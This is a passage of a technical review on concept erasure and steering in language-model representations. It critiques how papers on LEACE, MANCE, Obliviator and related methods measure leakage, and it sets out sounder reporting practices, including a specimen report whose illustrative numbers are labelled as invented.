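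This is possible because, for a small edit, the change in the model's preference for an answer is approximately g·v, where v is the steering vector and g contains the sensitivity of the preference to each coordinate. Only the part of v along g matters. Suppose g = (1, 0, 0). The vectors (1, 4, 0) and (1, 0, 4) have a cosine of only 0.06, but both raise the preference by 1. If the true mean gap is (1, 0, 4), however, subtracting (1, 4, 0) from one group leaves a gap of (0, −4, 4), which is longer than the original. A vector can therefore steer well when g·v is roughly right, even if it fails to match the means, which requires all d coordinates to be right.

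The same calculation shows why steering can work well on average but fail on many inputs. The sensitivities differ between inputs, and wherever g·v is negative, the vector has the opposite of its intended effect. Matching the means more accurately wouldn't solve this, since translation adds the same vector to every input it steers. Given the failures that Tan and colleagues found, the edit should adapt to the input, or tests should at least report the share of inputs that moved the wrong way.

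In the toxicity experiment with the gate, matching the covariances as well as the means gave a lower probability of toxic text than matching the means alone (0.09 against 0.16), which seems to favour closer matching. But it also gave a higher perplexity (24.2 against 22.7), so the covariance map may simply have been a stronger edit. The ungated translation matched neither the means nor the covariances, yet it reached 0.11 with a perplexity of 23.7. A fairer comparison would adjust the strength of the translation until both maps raise perplexity equally, and then compare toxicity.

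Passing behavioral tests is also not enough for some purposes. If a company steers representations so that a later classifier can't use gender, the mean representations of the gender groups must match on the inputs that classifier will see. The cosine of 0.07 between two prompt formats shows that a vector could fail almost completely at this task while passing every behavioral test in the thesis.

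## How studies report leakage, and what their numbers can show

Studies of erasure usually measure leakage by a probe's score, but the meaning of that score depends on which data trained the eraser and the probe. These choices vary a lot between papers. *LEACE* and the SPLINCE paper by Holstege and colleagues study linear erasers, while three newer papers also try to stop nonlinear probes:

- Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, change the representations step by step to reduce a general measure of statistical dependence on the concept.
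- Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, repeatedly train a neural network to detect the concept and move each representation to make detection harder, while keeping it close to the representations of natural inputs.
- Simai and colleagues train an autoencoder, a network that compresses a representation into a code and then rebuilds it. The decoder also receives the concept label, so the code doesn't need to contain it.

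The table compares how the five papers test for leakage. "Not stated" means that the paper's description of its experiments doesn't specify the data.

| | *LEACE* | Holstege and colleagues | Akbari and colleagues | Avitan and colleagues | Simai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data for the eraser | Biographies, split not stated | Training split | Not stated | Training split | Training split |
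| Data for the probe | Not stated | No probe for the erased concept | Not stated | Same training split | Not stated |
| Test data | Not stated | Test split | Not stated | Test split | Held-out for a permutation test, not stated for probes |
| Probe | Logistic regression | None | Strongest of several nonlinear probes | Small neural network | Strongest of three runs of a deeper network |
| Score | Accuracy against chance | Accuracy on another task | Accuracy against the majority rate | Accuracy minus the majority rate | Accuracy against the majority rate |
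| Uncertainty | None | 95% intervals from 3 or 5 runs | Five runs | None | Best of five runs shown |
| Different population | None for leakage | Different label mix, other task only | Several label mixes within one dataset | None | None |

None of these evaluations measures leakage on a dataset, domain or language other than the one used to fit the eraser.

### The probe needs its own training data

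Avitan and colleagues drew 12,000 examples for each text concept and split them into 7,200 for training, 2,400 for validation and 2,400 for testing. They fitted the eraser on the training examples and used the validation examples only to decide when to stop training the probe, so the probe must have been trained on the same examples as the eraser.

This design can hide estimation error even though the test examples are new. After LEACE, a linear probe trained on the eraser's own examples outputs a constant, which scores at chance on any test set. An attacker with other labelled examples could still find the remaining gap between the group means. The largest model in the study has 5,376 dimensions. At that size, for balanced Gaussian groups with a squared gap of 4, the weak-concept formula implies that LEACE fitted to 7,200 examples would leave 43% of the squared gap, enough for a linear classifier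 to reach an AUROC of 0.82.

The neural network in the study still beat the majority rate by 18 to 19 points on average after LEACE. Since the means were equal on its training data, this is probably mostly nonlinear leakage, and an attacker with separate examples might do even better. Training a probe on the edited examples could hide more leakage with MANCE, which edits them specifically to defeat such probes. They may retain less information about the concept than new examples do, so the probe may miss leakage in the new ones.

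### Choosing the best result

MANCE runs for 60 rounds, and Avitan and colleagues evaluated the rounds on the test data. Among the rounds that didn't lower accuracy on another concept by more than a set limit, they reported the one whose probe accuracy was closest to the majority rate. Suppose the true accuracy stayed 2 points above the majority rate in every round, and each measurement had an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 point. There would be a 98% chance of measuring an accuracy within half a point of the majority rate in at least one round. The actual bias from choosing a round this way is smaller, because all rounds share the same test examples and their errors are correlated. The other iterative methods in the comparison get the same advantage, but LEACE doesn't because it produces only one result.

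Half a point is also the paper's threshold for counting a concept as erased. With 2,400 test examples, the standard error of an accuracy near 50% is about 1 point. With the 300 images in each CelebA test set, it is 2.9 points.

Averages can also depend on which cases they include. Avitan and colleagues leave out a method's result when none of its rounds stays within the limit. For Obliviator under the strictest limit, the average leakage is 0.0 points over 13 combinations of model and concept in one of their tables, and 4.3 points over all 39 in another.

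Simai and colleagues trained each eraser with five random seeds and reported the one with the best balance of low leakage and high accuracy on another task. If this balance is normally distributed across seeds, the best of five runs is on average 1.16 standard deviations better than the mean. They also trained each leakage probe three times and kept the highest accuracy, which raises the reported leakage. Reporting results for all five seeds would show how reliable the method is.

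A language model's output can depend on the hardware it runs on. Simai and colleagues ran an unedited model on two types of graphics processor, and 232 of 1,000 continuations differed even though they always chose the most likely token. They therefore compared text-generation results only within a single run.

### Accuracy near the majority rate

Four of the five papers measure leakage by accuracy, which can make leakage look harmless when the concept is rare. Suppose 10% of inputs have the concept and the best linear score separates two Gaussian groups by one standard deviation. The score's AUROC is 0.76, but the most accurate classifier labels almost every input as lacking the concept. It is right 90.1% of the time, compared with 90% for always guessing the majority. This 0.1-point gain is below the half-point threshold, so the concept would count as erased.

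An attacker could still use the score to list the most likely cases. AUROC would reveal the leak, and so would accuracy on a balanced test set, where the same score would classify 69% of the inputs correctly.

### Leakage within subgroups

AUROC can also mislead when the concept is associated with another label. He and colleagues split it into comparisons between inputs that share the other label's value and comparisons between inputs that don't. In their radiographs, chest tubes and collapsed lungs are so strongly associated that a random image with a tube and a random image without one have the same diagnosis only about 20% of the time. A score could therefore rank 80% of these same-diagnosis pairs correctly and still have an overall AUROC of about 0.5 if it ranked only 42% of the remaining pairs correctly.

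Another common check compares the probe's performance with how well the other label alone predicts the erased concept. The diagnosis alone predicts a chest tube with an AUROC of about 0.88. An attack on the erased representations that reaches 0.80 might still detect tubes among patients with the same diagnosis, even though it scores below that baseline. He and colleagues recommend measuring AUROC within each diagnosis and reporting the two values separately, since an average can hide high leakage in one subgroup.

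### Frozen and retrained probes

A probe trained before the edit and then frozen shows whether existing classifiers, or the model's own later layers, can still detect the concept. Retraining the probe on edited representations shows whether a new classifier could learn to detect it, and can give the opposite result.

Simai and colleagues report both kinds of result for steering. They steered Qwen2.5-7B's representations of toxic prompts towards those of non-toxic prompts. They also steered Llama 2 7B's representations of biographies towards the opposite gender, with the model's own output layer as the frozen classifier. The table shows how often each edit changed the frozen classifier's answer as intended, and how accurately a retrained probe recovered the original label.

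| Edit | Toxicity: frozen probe sees non-toxic | Toxicity: retrained accuracy | Gender: output layer prefers target | Gender: retrained accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.6% | 86.8% | – | 78.1% |
| Mean matching | 79.5% | 99.2% | 81.4% | 93.8% |
| Activation addition | 99.4% | 100.0% | 92.6% | 99.3% |
| Mean-and-covariance matching | 93.7% | 71.3% | 90.2% | 89.1% |
| Autoencoder | 92.9% | 77.1% | 99.2% | 63.3% |

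Activation addition made the frozen toxicity probe misclassify almost every time, but it also allowed a retrained probe to recover toxicity perfectly. Adding the same vector to every representation would have left the retrained probe's accuracy unchanged. The increase suggests that the edit moved only the toxic group, and that the retrained probe could detect toxicity from the shift itself.

A retrained probe can miss information that remains in the representations, so accuracy near the baseline doesn't prove that erasure succeeded. After mean-and-covariance matching, a retrained probe predicted toxicity with 71.3% accuracy, about the same as the 71.4% achieved from the prompt's topic alone. When Simai and colleagues undid the map with its inverse and trained a new probe, accuracy rose to 84.9%. The inverse is also an affine map. If they applied it to all representations alike, the first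 layer of the original probe could in principle have learned it, and 71.3% reflects the difficulty of training the probe rather than a lack of information.

Measured leakage also depends on the type of probe. On a dataset of tweets, a four-layer network recovered the writer's dialect from the autoencoder's code with 52.9% accuracy, close to the majority rate of 50.1%, but a nearest-neighbour classifier reached 57.3%.

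A frozen probe can also be the better attacker when erased examples are scarce, so it makes sense to report both.

### Which population trained the probe

After a distribution shift, measured leakage also depends on which population the probe was trained on. In the earlier example, the mean gap shifts from (2, 0) to (2, 1), and LEACE uses perfect estimates from the old population. A linear probe trained on erased data from the old population outputs a constant, so its AUROC in the new population is 0.5. A linear probe trained on erased data from the new population reaches 0.76.

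The first result shows whether a probe trained on the old population would work in the new one, and the second shows whether the concept can be recovered in the new population at all. We need the second to judge how well an eraser protects the concept. A score well below 0.5 for the old probe in the new population also counts as leakage, because an attacker can reverse the probe's output.

Holstege and colleagues came close to testing leakage under a shift. They erased gender from representations of biographies, using training sets in which gender was more and more strongly correlated with being a professor. In the most extreme set, 90% of the men and 10% of the women were professors. The test set had no correlation between the two. As the training correlation grew, SPLINCE preserved the ability to recognise professors better than LEACE did. In the most extreme case, LEACE kept only 7% of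 the squared length of the covariance between the representation and the professor label.

These results measure usefulness. The paper doesn't report whether a probe could recover gender in the test set, although this change in the label mix can expose the erased concept. Training another classifier to predict gender in the uncorrelated mix would have tested for leakage.

Their experiment on stereotypes gives some indirect evidence. They erased a profession's gender stereotype from Llama models while trying to keep factual gender, as in "waitress". They fitted the erasure on 219 professions and tested it on 101 others, chosen so that the stereotype and factual scores were uncorrelated. In the unedited Llama 2 7B, raising the stereotype score by one unit multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by 3.59. A factor of 1 would mean no dependence, and the factor was 0.85 after LEACE and 0.79 after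 SPLINCE.

Across three models and three erasers, all nine factors were between 0.79 and 0.88, so the erasers slightly overcorrected. A change in the label mix could explain this. The log-odds of "he" over "she" are a linear function of the edited representation, so erasure makes them uncorrelated with the stereotype score on the fitting data. If stereotype and factual gender are positively correlated in that data, a slightly negative response to the stereotype must offset the model's response to factual gender. When that correlation is removed, the negative response becomes visible. But 219 professions are few enough that estimation error could also be the cause, and we can't tell the two causes apart without an eraser refitted on the new mix.

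Akbari and colleagues varied the association between dialect and sentiment in tweets. In one setting, 80% of the happy tweets but 20% of the sad ones were in African-American English. Obliviator lost more sentiment accuracy for the same reduction in dialect leakage when the association was stronger. They attribute this to a biased estimate of the dependence between the representation and dialect. The experiment doesn't show how well an eraser fitted to one mix of tweets hides dialect in another, because they don't report that the fitting and test mixes differed.

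Text generation can also involve a distribution shift. Simai and colleagues trained their autoencoder on the representation of each prompt's last token, then used it at every step of generation. Replacing each representation with the autoencoder's output raised perplexity from 3.44 to 2,807. The text deteriorated in the same way when they rebuilt the representations without steering them, so they attribute the damage to reconstruction error. A version with a larger code, trained on the last four tokens, had a perplexity of 10.9. Because both the code size and the training tokens changed, the comparison doesn't show how much of the damage came from the shift. Perplexity also measures text quality, which doesn't show whether the representations leak the concept.

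Fan and colleagues likewise checked only search quality when they applied their erasers to other document collections. The tests on new speakers and on new people wearing a headband did measure the erased concept itself, but each used only one kind of recording.

### Permutation baselines

Even without leakage, a probe rarely scores exactly 0.5 on a finite test set. A permutation baseline shows how far chance alone can move the score from 0.5. The researcher shuffles the concept labels in the probe's training data, retrains the probe, tests it against the true labels, and repeats this many times. The real score should count as leakage only if it is higher than nearly all the shuffled ones. He et al. used such a baseline in their chest-tube experiment.

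The shuffling has to preserve the structure of the data. To test for leakage within diagnoses, researchers should shuffle labels only among patients with the same diagnosis. If each person contributes 20 photographs with the same label, researchers should shuffle labels between people, so that each person's photographs still share one label. Shuffling the labels of individual photographs would make the baseline too narrow and could make ordinary differences between people look like leakage.

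A permutation test can also work without a probe. On held-out tweets, Simai and colleagues measured the dependence between the erased code and the writer's dialect, and compared it with 500 shuffles. They repeated the test on 20 separate subsamples of each size. The table shows how many tests detected dependence at the 5% level.

| Dataset | 1,000 tweets | 2,000 tweets | 5,000 tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
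| Mentions | 0 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Sentiment | 0 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

If no information remained, about one test in 20 would still detect dependence by chance, and four or more of 20 would do so less than 2% of the time. The results for 2,000 tweets therefore suggest that some information remains, and those for 5,000 leave little doubt. With 1,000 tweets per test, the erasure would have looked perfect, so a permutation test that finds nothing should be reported with an estimate of the smallest leak it could have detected.

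### A specimen report

Suppose a company wants to erase gender from 768-dimensional representations of biographies on website A, and later use the same eraser on website B. Each biography is about a different person, and half are about women. The company fits LEACE to 10,000 biographies from A. It collects another 15,000 from each website, 10,000 to train the probes and 5,000 to test them. It also collects 10,000 more from B to refit the eraser.

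Before erasure, the squared mean gap is 4 on both websites, but its direction differs slightly between them. An eraser with perfect estimates from A would leave a squared gap of 0.5 on B. The gaps and the linear probe's scores below follow from the earlier formulas, but the neural network's scores are invented. Both probes train on biographies from the same website as the test biographies, with no overlap between the two sets, and the same eraser edits both sets.

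| Test biographies | Data for the eraser | Squared gap | Linear AUROC | Network AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website A | 10,000 from A | 0.29 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Website A | The test biographies | 0 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Website B | 10,000 from A | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Website B | 10,000 from B | 0.29 | 0.60 | 0.84 |

The company also retrains both probes 200 times with shuffled gender labels. In 97.5% of these runs, the AUROC is at most 0.52. It could then report its results like this:

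> On new biographies from website A, a linear probe detects gender with an AUROC of 0.60, above the permutation baseline of 0.52. Fitting the LEACE eraser to the test biographies removes this leakage, which suggests estimation error, so more fitting data should reduce it. On website B, the linear probe's AUROC is 0.70. Refitting the eraser on an equally large sample from B lowers it to 0.60, so the mean gap differs between the websites, and more data from A won't correct that. A neural network has an AUROC of 0.82 on website A even when the test means are exactly equal. This leakage is nonlinear, and neither more data nor refitting the eraser will remove it.

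The squared gaps help because AUROC values aren't additive. On B, the squared gap is 0.46 larger with the old eraser than with the refitted one, close to the 0.5 that the shift would cause if the estimates were perfect. To measure these gaps, the company has to subtract the contribution of sampling error in the test means. With 5,000 biographies, that contribution is about 0.61, which is larger than most of the gaps themselves.

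The company should also repeat the procedure with several fitting samples, since resampling only the test biographies would not capture the variation between erasers fitted on different samples. Because gender is associated with profession, the company should calculate the AUROC within each profession that has enough biographies of both men and women.
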